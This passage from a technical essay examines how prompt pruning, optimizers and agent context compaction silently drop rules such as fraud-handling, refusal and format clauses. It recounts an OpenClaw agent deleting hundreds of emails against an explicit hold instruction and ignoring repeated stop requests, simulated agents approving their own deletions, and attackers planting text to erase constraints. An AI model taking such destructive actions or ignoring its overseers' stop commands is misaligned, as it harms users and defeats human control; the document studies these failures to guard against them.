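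Even careful margins filter out only some of the harm. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sample sizes of 174 medical trials to simulate which treatments would pass. In their middle scenario, 69% of the new treatments tested were worse than the standard one, as were about 52% of those that passed. These percentages depend on the assumed mix of good and bad treatments. Pruning may start from a less favorable mix, since deleting a clause that works does some harm unless the shorter prompt helps elsewhere.

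### When the length reward decides

Better measurement stops helping once the search adds a reward for brevity. Let *r* be the reward per token saved and *L* the length of a clause in tokens. Deleting the clause costs *p* × *d* in accuracy and gains *r* × *L*, so even with perfect measurement the search deletes it whenever

$$p\,d < r\,L$$

Suppose the reward is 0.0001 (0.01 points) per token, a fifth of the rate in the earlier example. Deleting E lowers the score by 0.08 points but earns a reward of 0.4, so E is deleted. Deleting D lowers the score by 0.2 points and earns 0.15, while deleting C lowers it by a full point and earns 0.1, so both stay.

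Length matters as much as rarity here. For the search to keep E, coercion would have to be more than five times as common, or the clause would have to be shorter than 8 tokens. A rule that describes an unusual situation and what to do about it will usually be longer than a rule about decimals. Adding more test questions would only make the search more likely to delete E.

By its own terms, the search is right. The trouble is that the score treats every failure as equal, so helping a fraudster empty an account counts the same as a wrong answer about a card fee. Let *h* be the cost of a failure relative to an ordinary wrong answer. The condition for deleting a clause becomes

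$$p\,d\,h < r\,L$$

For E, the two sides are equal at *h* = 5, so the bank should keep the clause if it considers a missed coercion more than five times as bad as an ordinary mistake.

The result is more lopsided when measured in money. Xu and colleagues estimate that cutting roughly 1,900 tokens saves $8,000 per million calls, or about $4 per million tokens. At that price, including E costs the bank about $170 per million calls. Of those million customers, 1,000 are under coercion, and the assistant fails 800 more of them if E is removed. The clause pays for itself if each failure costs the bank more than 21 cents.

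The same price can be used to check the reward. Removing one token from a million calls saves about $4. With a reward of 0.0001, that saving counts as much as 100 correct answers, which values an ordinary correct answer at about four cents. An engineer who thinks a correct answer is worth more than that should lower the reward. Any accuracy the model gains from a shorter prompt already appears in the score, so raising the reward to account for it would count it twice.

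The weak point of this calculation is that someone has to estimate *p*, *d* and *h*. The bank's scoring set provides none of them for E, and a cautious colleague can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any clause. Still, a rough guess is better than implicitly assuming that *h* is 1. With a break-even point of 21 cents, the guess can be off by a factor of a hundred without changing the decision.

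### How small errors add up

Measuring the tolerance against the last accepted prompt has an equivalent in drug trials, which Schumi and Wittes call biocreep. Drug A clearly beats a placebo, drug B proves non-inferior to A, and drug C later proves non-inferior to B. If the margins were too wide, C could be worse than the placebo.

The bank should always compare pruned prompts with the original prompt. This limits the total loss in the average score, but that loss can still fall entirely on emergencies. A one-point tolerance allows the deletion of twelve clauses like E, each covering a different emergency, for a combined drop of 0.96 points.

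Noise makes the accumulation worse because the search keeps whichever candidate scored best, and the best score is partly luck. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for how much the best of *k* candidates will seem to gain when none is truly better than the original:

$$\text{apparent gain} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

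Here σ is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences. For the first round of backward elimination on a 40-clause prompt, with 200 questions and σ² at 0.03, the formula gives 3.3 points. Hu and Tang point out that the formula overestimates when *k* is small. A closer figure for 40 independent candidates is 2.6 points. Candidates that share most of their text also tend to have correlated errors, which lowers the figure further. Even so, a deletion that lowers the true score by a point or two can look like an improvement.

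Giummarra and colleagues saw this happen with SkillOpt, a program that adds, deletes or replaces text in a skill file and keeps an edit only if the score on a selection set rises. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and 50 mathematics problems, SkillOpt evaluated 20 edits and reported a gain of 6 points. The gain on 250 new problems was 0.4 points. When the researchers simulated 20 edits with no real effect, the best one typically showed a gain of 6.2 points, so luck could account for about all of the reported gain. On a question-answering task, SkillOpt accepted one edit that raised the selection score by 0.8 points, but the score on new questions fell by 6.2 points.

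Some gains were real. GEPA, another optimizer in the same study, raised the model's accuracy on the new mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%.

Hu and Tang measured the effect over whole runs, in which small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored higher. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals were real improvements. The final score overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

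Their theory also predicts that if every proposal is slightly harmful and each round uses fresh questions, accuracy should drift downward even though every accepted change appears to improve it. They saw such a decline in their exploratory runs but not in their larger preregistered study. The stricter acceptance rules they tried produced no better final prompts than keeping the highest scorer. None of these experiments deleted clauses one at a time, so they show how selection inflates a score but not how many needed clauses pruning removes.

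Most pruning programs reuse the same scoring set throughout, which causes a related problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates it with 10,000 random variables and random yes-or-no labels, which no method could predict with more than 50% accuracy. An imaginary analyst picked the variables that seemed to correlate with the labels, confirmed each one on a separate holdout set, and combined 500 of them into a predictor. When tested on the same holdout set, the predictor appeared to be over 63% accurate.

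Each variable had passed a legitimate check, but the checks had selected variables that happened to fit the holdout set, so the set was no longer an independent test. Backward elimination on a 40-clause prompt can use the same 200 questions for scoring more than 800 times, and it keeps the clauses that happen to maintain the score on those particular questions.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which limits what an analyst learns about the holdout set. It compares a result on the training data with the result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. An analyst can then check many more ideas before the holdout set stops being reliable.

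A simpler remedy is to keep some questions out of the search. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. This check would rarely help with the coercion clause, since 64 random questions would contain no coerced customer 94% of the time.

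## Formats, refusals and overlapping rules that the score does not register

A clause can apply to every question in the scoring set and still have no effect on the score. In the bank's prompt, every question triggers B, the JSON rule, but the grader doesn't check whether answers follow it. Adding more questions of the same sort wouldn't change that.

### Lenient extraction

The bank's grader uses lenient extraction, which means it finds the answer in a badly formatted reply and ignores the format error. This is often sensible. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to return a single JSON object and nothing else. The model broke that rule on 90.4% of questions from one benchmark and 99.5% from another, mostly by putting the object inside a code fence, the marks that separate code from ordinary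 text. A strict grader would have failed nearly every reply, whether or not the answer was right.

Lenient grading does no harm if the live system is equally lenient. The bank's display program is stricter, so it fails on some outputs that the grader passes, and the grader's scores determine what gets pruned.

Compression can also damage a format rule without deleting it. In *SkillZip Pro*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed the instructions of a content-moderation service. One compressed version scattered the output format, including two worked JSON examples and a list of permitted labels, across separate sections. It got 88% of 100 moderation tasks right, and a version with the format section back in one piece got 89%. Accuracy covered only the verdict, violation or no violation, so it could not have shown whether the format still worked, which Bai and colleagues checked separately.

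### Han and Kim's preregistered study

Han and Kim's preprint is the most direct test so far of what happens to a prompt's requirements when an optimizer raises a score that doesn't measure them. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs and recorded them in their code repository, though not with an outside registry.

The optimizers tested were TextGrad, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA uses a language model to review a prompt's results and rewrite the prompt, and it keeps several candidates that do best on different questions. MIPROv2 proposes instructions and uses small test batches to learn which ones are likely to score well. All three optimizers could rewrite the whole prompt, and none was rewarded for making it shorter.

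The study used three tasks. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs, SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage that may not contain the answer, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as length limits. For the two question-answering tasks, the initial prompt had one sentence for each of these requirements, and a program checked each one:

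| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Return only a JSON object with the given keys | The whole reply parses as JSON with exactly those keys |
| Cite the titles of supporting paragraphs (HotpotQA only) | Every cited title is in the input, with at least one citation if the question is answerable |
| Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the context lacks the information | The answer is that word on unanswerable questions |
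| Keep the answer to 20 words | Word count |

The optimizers received only the exact-match score, which is the share of answers that match the reference after lenient extraction. All the questions used during optimization were answerable, so none triggered the abstention rule. The final test added unanswerable questions, which made up 150 of the 450 questions for HotpotQA and 200 of the 400 for SQuAD 2.0. Haiku 4.5 answered the questions in at most 200 tokens, and a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proposed the new prompts. Each optimizer ran three times on each task.

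For each requirement, Han and Kim compared the replies to the initial and optimized prompts question by question:

$$\text{net regression} = \frac{\text{new violations} - \text{repaired violations}}{\text{test questions}}$$

On HotpotQA, all three optimizers raised exact match by 21 to 34 points but made citations worse, with a net regression of 10.7 points for TextGrad, 22.3 for GEPA and 41.6 for MIPROv2. The other tasks showed little regression. On SQuAD 2.0, the optimized prompts slightly improved abstention, and on IFEval, the initial prompt already scored about 91% and hardly changed.

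Han and Kim noticed that violations of different requirements rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs, which suggested a common cause. The optimized prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and many replies reached the 200-token limit before the object appeared. Under rules Han and Kim had fixed in advance, a reply with no JSON object counted as violating every content requirement that applied to it. Such replies accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. All 1,629 unreadable replies in the study were exactly 200 tokens long.

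They ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

| HotpotQA | Limit | Initial | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Replies with no readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression in citations (points) | 200 | n/a | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
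| | 1,024 | n/a | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

With the higher limit, the damage to citations, abstention and answer length almost disappeared. Han and Kim planned this analysis only after seeing the first results and ran no significance tests on it, but the mechanism is hard to doubt.

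The remaining violation was of the JSON rule. Even with a 1,024-token limit, 26 to 62% of replies to the optimized prompts put reasoning before the JSON object, compared with 2.7% for the initial prompt. A program that parses strictly fails on all of these replies, while lenient extraction gives them full marks. With a 200-token limit, MIPROv2's prompts left almost half the replies without an answer but still doubled the score, because the replies that finished were much more accurate.

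The optimizers kept the requirement's key phrase in 61 of 63 cases, but 27 of those 61 still showed some regression. Han and Kim searched only for the phrase, so they would have missed a new sentence that contradicted it.

They also tried two gates, rules meant to stop an optimizer from adopting a prompt that breaks unscored requirements. Neither gate met the criterion for success, which was to cut new violations by at least half while keeping exact match within one point of the ungated result.

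The selection gate rechecked the three best prompts from each run on the validation questions and 50 unanswerable ones. A prompt passed only if its net regression was zero or less on every requirement. On HotpotQA the gate rejected all 21 optimized candidates and reverted to the initial prompt every time, which removed both the violations and the entire gain in accuracy. Truncation contributed to the rejections, but the rule was also too strict for sets of 150 to 200 questions, where one changed answer can disqualify a candidate. When Han and Kim compared the initial prompt with itself, it failed in three runs.

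During the search, the in-loop gate gave a score of zero to any reply that broke a requirement and passed the violation on to the model proposing new prompts. New violations fell by 28 to 69% for GEPA and TextGrad, but GEPA lost 6 points of exact match on HotpotQA and TextGrad lost 14. One TextGrad run removed over 90% of new violations and gained 1.7 points, but it failed because its confidence interval included a loss of 1.3 points, slightly more than the rule allowed. All six of MIPROv2's question-answering runs ended with the initial prompt. Replies to that prompt broke the JSON rule so often that it started near zero under this gate, but Han and Kim did not determine why no alternative replaced it.

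The study used one model to answer the questions, allowed each run only 500 calls to it, and could not have reliably detected a net regression below about 15 points. Nearly all the damage came from one task and a token limit that Han and Kim had not chosen in order to study truncation. Answers under the initial prompt already broke the JSON rule on most questions, so results on the strict format check could not get much worse.

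Even so, the results count against the broad claim that optimizers weaken whatever the score doesn't measure. The abstention rule is the best example. No question during optimization required it, yet the model followed it about as often as before once it had enough room to finish its answer.

However, the study doesn't test pruning. Without a reward for shorter prompts, an optimizer gains nothing by deleting a sentence that doesn't affect the score. A pruning program using the same answerable questions would probably have measured no benefit from the abstention sentence and could have deleted it under the rule that the score must not fall. It is unknown how often Haiku would abstain without that sentence.

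### Refusal clauses and model defaults

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, so removing a clause that forbids helping with forged documents may have no effect on the score, even on test questions that ask for forged documents. That measurement is correct for that model and those questions. But if the bank switches to a cheaper model, or requests arrive in another form, the removal effect can go from zero to large without anyone editing the prompt.

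How much a safety instruction helps can depend on the form of the request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes attacks in which the model has to combine pieces of information from a long text before the harm is apparent. GPT-4.1 responded safely 20% of the time, and 76% of the time when a system prompt asked it to consider the potential harm of the combined information. An engineer who tested the same instruction only on openly harmful requests might have found little benefit.

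*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that safe behavior in text does not carry over to an agent's tool calls. Its experiments compare a neutral system prompt with versions that either tell the agent to check that an action is authorized or encourage it to use tools freely. If the bank lets its assistant look up accounts as well as answer questions, its old refusal tests no longer cover everything the assistant can do.

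Refusal clauses may often appear to have no effect because they change a model's internal representations very little. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared these representations in 17 models under 20 system prompts. Formatting instructions and personas changed them a lot, while safety instructions changed them about as little as a minimal prompt did. Prompts that restricted the model affected it in almost the same way as prompts that declared it had no restrictions. But a small internal change doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior, and the 56-point difference for GPT-4.1 shows how much a safety prompt can matter on some inputs.

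A refusal clause can also lower the score. With the same safety prompt, GPT-5.2 refused 13.3% of harmless but sensitive questions, up from 2.3%, and GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, refused 11.7%, up from 4.7%. If the grader counts those refusals as failures, deleting the clause raises the score.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests that this cost is hard to avoid. It uses signal detection theory, which separates a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones from its readiness to refuse. If *u* is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and *b* the share of benign ones, then

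$$\text{separation} = z(u) - z(b), \qquad \text{threshold} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(u) + z(b)]$$

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The system prompts in the study moved the threshold much more than the separation, which depended mainly on the model. Suppose a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 5% of benign ones. A clause that lowers the threshold by 0.5 without changing the separation raises those figures to 91% and 13%.

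Whether the score rewards such a clause depends on the mix of requests in the scoring set. Exam questions and routine support queries give a model nothing it should refuse, so on such a set the clause can only lower the score, by misfiring. The bank's clause E can lower the score even on a perfectly representative set. Removing E would otherwise reduce accuracy by 0.08 points, so if E mistakenly sends more than one ordinary customer in 1,250 to the fraud team, deleting it raises the average. Even the strictest acceptance rule, which requires the score to rise, would then allow the deletion.

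Adding unsafe requests to the scoring set doesn't fully solve this if the grader combines all the results into one score. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) studies pruning in small language models, not prompts, where some layers were removed and the models were then retrained. One original model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of benign ones. A pruned version, retrained without safety data, refused 50% and 6%. Averaging the share of unsafe requests refused with the share of benign ones answered gives 73% for the original and 72% for the pruned version, so the average hides the drop in refusals of unsafe requests.

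### Masking between clauses

A clause also shows no effect when another clause does the same work. Suppose the bank's prompt has a sixth clause, F, which tells the assistant to show only the last four digits of a card number. An engineer writes ten test questions in which a customer types in a full number, and gets these results:

| Clauses in the prompt | Correct replies out of 10 |
|---|---|
| D and F | 10 |
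| D only | 10 |
| F only | 10 |
| Neither | 6 |

Leave-one-out gives both clauses a value of zero, as it does for any redundant pair, but deleting both makes the assistant repeat four card numbers. An engineer who deletes D and tests again finds that deleting F would now make four replies fail, and keeps it. Retesting protects F only if a test question includes a card number. The bank's original 200 questions had one customer who gave a card number, and that customer got a correct reply even without D, so F could be deleted next with no change in the score.

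Shapley values handle the pair better. D is worth four replies if the program adds it before F and nothing if it adds it afterwards, for an average of two. F also gets two, so together they account for all four replies. But a program that deletes every clause below a cutoff of, say, three replies would still delete both. The reading prompt that TextGrad wrote bans stray spaces in four places. If the four bans work equally well, each gets only a quarter of the credit for a rule that may matter a lot.

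In *What Is a Skill Worth?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built artificial skills with known redundant pairs, and leave-one-out gave those pairs a value of zero. They also found this masking in a real spreadsheet skill that an optimizer had written. Removing either of two matched rules barely changed the agent's score, but removing both clearly lowered it.

SkillSV estimates Shapley values and skips combinations of parts that would leave a broken document, such as one with a rule that refers to a deleted script. As a check, the values of all the parts of each skill were added up. The spreadsheet skill's content raised the score by 50 points, and its SkillSV values added up to 48, while its leave-one-out values added up to −50. This contrast is weaker evidence for SkillSV than it looks, because SkillSV adds parts one at a time and records each gain, so the gains have to add up to roughly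 the total even if the credit goes to the wrong parts. The leave-one-out sum was also very noisy, with an interval from −150 to +50.

The pruning results are better evidence. Li and colleagues deleted parts of each skill in order of value, lowest first, and tested the shortened skills on new tasks. SkillSV preserved performance slightly better than leave-one-out on average across four benchmarks. They also had a language model rewrite the skills using the SkillSV values, which cut them to 69% of their length on average. They call this compression lossless because no benchmark showed a significant change, but the interval for the mathematics skill included a loss of 14.5 points.

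Two rules that look redundant in an easy test may both be necessary in a hard one. *ZenBrain* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, reports a similar effect it calls "cooperative masking", in which components that appeared to contribute nothing under moderate load mattered under stress. The components were simulated stand-ins, and the paper offers the wider lesson only as a conjecture. For the bank, that lesson would mean testing D and F on long conversations and insistent customers before calling either one redundant.

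Bai and colleagues guard against masking without using a score. SkillZip Pro may delete a passage if another passage already covers it, but if both are candidates for deletion, it can't use each to justify removing the other. This works for duplicates inside the text, but not when the duplicate is the model's own default behavior, which nobody can find by reading the prompt.

### What nobody has tested directly

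No one appears to have published an experiment that prunes a prompt by score and then measures refusals or behavior in rare cases. Han and Kim measured unscored requirements, but nothing in their setup pushed the optimizers to delete text. Gao and colleagues did delete text, but judged the results by how well agents completed ordinary tasks.

The content-moderation service that Bai and colleagues studied comes closest. Its skill has a main file of about 20,000 tokens, and they tested it on 100 real cases, half of them violations and half normal. The original got 88% of the cases right, while two compressed versions, 71% and 76% shorter, got 70% and 62%. Nearly all the new errors were false positives, which rose from 10 to 29 and 35 respectively.

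Most of the harmful deletions removed exemptions, such as rules for authorized sellers, whitelisted exceptions and the amount of evidence required before flagging something. The compressor was supposed to detect required instructions, but it searched for English wording and the skill was written in Chinese, so it detected only 7 of 264.

This compressor did not use a score, and a pruning program that checked accuracy on the same 100 cases would have rejected both versions. It might not have rejected both if it had scored only the 50 violations, a set that a team worried mainly about missed violations could easily build. The original skill missed two of the violations and the compressed versions missed one and three, so the original would have scored 96% and the compressed versions 98% and 94%. The version with 98% also wrongly flagged 29 of the 50 normal cases, which this set would have left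 out.

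## Lost constraints in agents that summarise their own context

Agents lose instructions during normal work on long tasks. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the program that runs the agent frees space by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called context compaction. An instruction left out of the summary has no further effect unless someone repeats it or the agent finds it elsewhere.

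### How compaction works

The basic loop is even shorter than the one for pruning:

```
after each step:
    if the conversation has reached a set number of tokens:
        ask a model to summarise the conversation
        replace the conversation with the summary
        tell the agent to continue
```

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents usually summarise their context when it reaches 90 to 95% of the model's limit. The model doing the task normally writes the summary too. When the context fills up again, it writes the next summary from the previous one and whatever has happened since, so a rule missing from the first summary rarely comes back.

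Compaction cuts far more than pruning does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that compaction reduced conversations of 100,000 tokens to summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens, and that conversations a tenth as long produced summaries of about the same length.

Compaction, like pruning, selects text by how useful it is to the current task. Anthropic's default summarisation prompt instructs the model to include anything that would help the agent continue, such as the current state and the next steps. But pruning tests a deletion on a scoring set before accepting it, while in compaction a model rewrites everything at once, usually without any check on the result.

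Pruning and summarisation also affect different text. Many programs keep the system prompt intact and summarise only what comes after it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) put the same policies in different places and compared how often agents broke them before and after compaction. Violations rose by 50 points for a policy in a user's message, 45 for one in the agent's memory and 33 for one in a tool's output, but did not rise for one in the system message. The bank's coercion clause would therefore be safe from summarisation in the system prompt, but at risk if the assistant looked up the coercion procedure in a policy document halfway through a conversation.

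### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. According to her posts, quoted in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on what she called her toy inbox, and she said in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that it had done so for weeks. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

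The agent started deleting mail. Willison describes screenshots in which Yue asks what it is doing and then tells it to stop three times over the next three minutes. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central.

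The explanation is Yue's own, and no independent post-mortem appears to exist. TechCrunch said in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not verify what happened to her inbox. The OECD incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, is marked as AI-generated and adds no investigation.

Two details don't fit the explanation well. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the rule and had "violated" it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, since a model's account of its earlier behavior can be wrong. Compaction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message. None of the messages in the screenshots was that word alone.

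If Yue is right about the cause, weeks of success on the toy inbox were no evidence of how the agent would behave on the real one, because the toy inbox was too small to fill the context. The bank's test had the same gap, since none of its 200 questions involved a coerced customer.

Wang and colleagues simulated the case. They gave an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and instructed it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. When the conversation reached 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it with OpenClaw's summarisation prompt. After that, a scripted user sent only messages like "Keep going."

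The agent deleted mail in none of the 100 sessions before compaction, but in 30 of them afterwards. The summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the rule survived (8%). This is weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would give, because the sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases. Still, the results make Yue's explanation plausible.

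When the scripted user restated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these, it wrote its own approval and then acted on it. The summaries may have caused harm by changing the task as well as by omitting the rule, since at least one turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail and spam.

### How often constraints survive

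Wang and colleagues measured this more broadly with a test suite called CONPACT. They wrote 15 constraints, three for each of five types: actions the agent may take, information it may reveal, how it should work, which of several acceptable options it should prefer, and how its output should look. They inserted one constraint into the first user message of a long conversation, had a model compact the conversation, and asked GPT-5.4 whether the summary still stated the constraint. A human checker agreed with GPT-5.4 on all 50 sampled summaries.

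| Share of constraints kept | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only, no summary | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
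| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The conversations had about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4 mini. Wang and colleagues report that the methods kept 17% of constraints on average, or about 23% without the two methods that don't write a summary. Those two kept almost nothing, and one of them keeps only the last five turns, so it could hardly have kept a constraint from the first message. The range is more informative than the average, since the same model with the same prompt kept 98% of constraints in web research and 7% in chat. OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, which seems to help with agent tasks but not with chat. The chat test was also harsh, because each conversation joined more than a hundred separate ones, and a rule from the first may have looked irrelevant by the end.

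Among the models with public weights, instructions about how to work survived least often, and preferences tended to survive most often. Survival also depended on where a constraint appeared in the conversation. When gpt-oss-120b used OpenClaw's prompt on the tool-use conversations, it kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Halving the length of the conversation raised the figure for the first message to 59%.

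Constraints survived much more often in the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined. From 44 recorded sessions with Claude Code, they extracted 269 constraints that were still in force when compaction happened. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second, stricter judge. Summaries dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could change or do.

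Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from differences in the constraints. Over a third of those in the coding sessions described what the user wanted built, which any useful summary has to mention. The studies also used different models and different standards for judging preservation. Salle and colleagues counted a constraint as preserved if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues required a stated instruction.

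The gap is probably not mainly due to the conversations being artificial. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, using the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints, though GPT-5.4 mini was not tested on them.

Stronger models lose constraints too. Salle and colleagues studied ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The task has three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summarisation prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but this is how many of the three rules each summary left out:

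| Model | Rules missing, on average | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

On average, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 rules and the tenth left out 1.93. Some of that rise may come from a change in the mix of models. At the lowest thresholds, Opus 4.6 summarised its context much less often than the GPT models, so the later averages depend more on the two GPT models, which lost the most rules.

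Summary length also matters. When Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Chen's main experiments used a tight limit, so their results describe aggressive compaction.

### What agents do without the rule

Each of Chen's nine test tasks begins with a rule, continues with unrelated work, and ends with a request that the agent can't fulfil without breaking the rule. In one, a company forbids email to outside addresses and a user later asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden action.

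Seven models never broke a rule while it was still in their context. After one compaction they broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never received it. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen also found that an attacker can make the loss more likely by planting text in material the agent reads. Across runs of five models, including those with planted text, agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 cases where compaction had removed it and in none of the 90 where it remained.

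The effect of compaction depended heavily on which rule was lost. Compaction raised violations by 67 points for a rule to write emails only in English and by 62 for a ban on outside addresses. It had no effect on whether the models disclosed a customer's social security number or disabled audit logs, which they avoided anyway. Because default behavior masks the loss of such rules, tests of obvious dangers can miss the loss of a company's own rules.

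Changing which model writes the summary can also change how often an agent breaks the rules. GLM-5.1 broke them 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's. But with DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules 93% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 33%, so Chen goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent.

Salle and colleagues found a much weaker link between losing a rule in compaction and breaking it. They tracked each rule from one compaction to the next in ProgramBench runs that had no violation before the first compaction. Agents broke a missing rule in 23 of 3,940 such cases (0.6%) and a surviving one in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 missing constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of 137 surviving ones (19%). Either difference could be due to chance. Compaction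 could not have caused most of the cheating by Opus 4.6, because the model broke a rule before the first compaction in 10 of its 12 runs with violations.

These results are compatible with Chen's if we account for the trigger rate, *p*. All of Chen's sessions end with a request that triggers the missing rule, so *p* is 100%. An agent rebuilding a program may have no reason to use the internet between compactions, and half of the constraints missing from the coding sessions never became relevant again. The inbox experiment is closer to Chen's tasks because an agent sorting unwanted mail has an obvious opportunity to delete it.

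Some of the harm in long sessions would happen even without compaction. On CONPACT's tool-use conversations, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant answer to a two-option question 46% of the time with no constraint and 65% of the time with the constraint in the first message of the full conversation. When Wang and colleagues placed the constraint after the summary, just before the question, the figure was 98%. Evidently, a rule had little effect on the model when it appeared 100,000 tokens earlier. Chen's agents followed every rule that was still in their context, but their conversations were much shorter.

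### Keeping constraints out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the summariser to preserve constraints. Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to Anthropic's prompt and tested it on the chat conversations. The share of constraints kept rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3, so most were still lost.

A separate extractor did far better. After each user message, a small model checks for instructions meant to last and adds any it finds to a list. The program stores this list apart from the conversation and attaches it to every summary. The list contained 90–95% of the constraints, depending on the kind of conversation, and raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%. Restrictions on the agent's actions, the kind Yue needed, were the hardest to extract, and the list contained 88% of them.

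The extractor reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a policy that the agent found in a document. The agent can also break a rule that is in its context, as it did in the 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder.

Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, preserves a rule's exact wording by copying it to a store that compaction cannot change and putting it back after each summary. This takes about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. The agents completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was simply present in the full conversation, so pinning did not make them overcautious. But the program has to recognise a rule before it can pin it, and it can't pin a requirement that nobody has stated.

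Keeping the oldest messages word for word also prevented every violation in Chen's tests, where the rule came at the start. It would have been less reliable for Yue, whose request to check "this inbox too" suggests her instruction came later in the conversation.

### Steady task scores

This loss need not affect how well an agent does its task. Salle and colleagues ran agents on three benchmarks: ProgramBench; PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers; and PostTrainBench, which asks them to improve a small language model. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, but its scores barely changed, and Opus 4.6's scores barely changed either.

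One exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at settings of 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro compacted too rarely to be informative, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to show an effect either way. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks and only runs that produced a valid submission.

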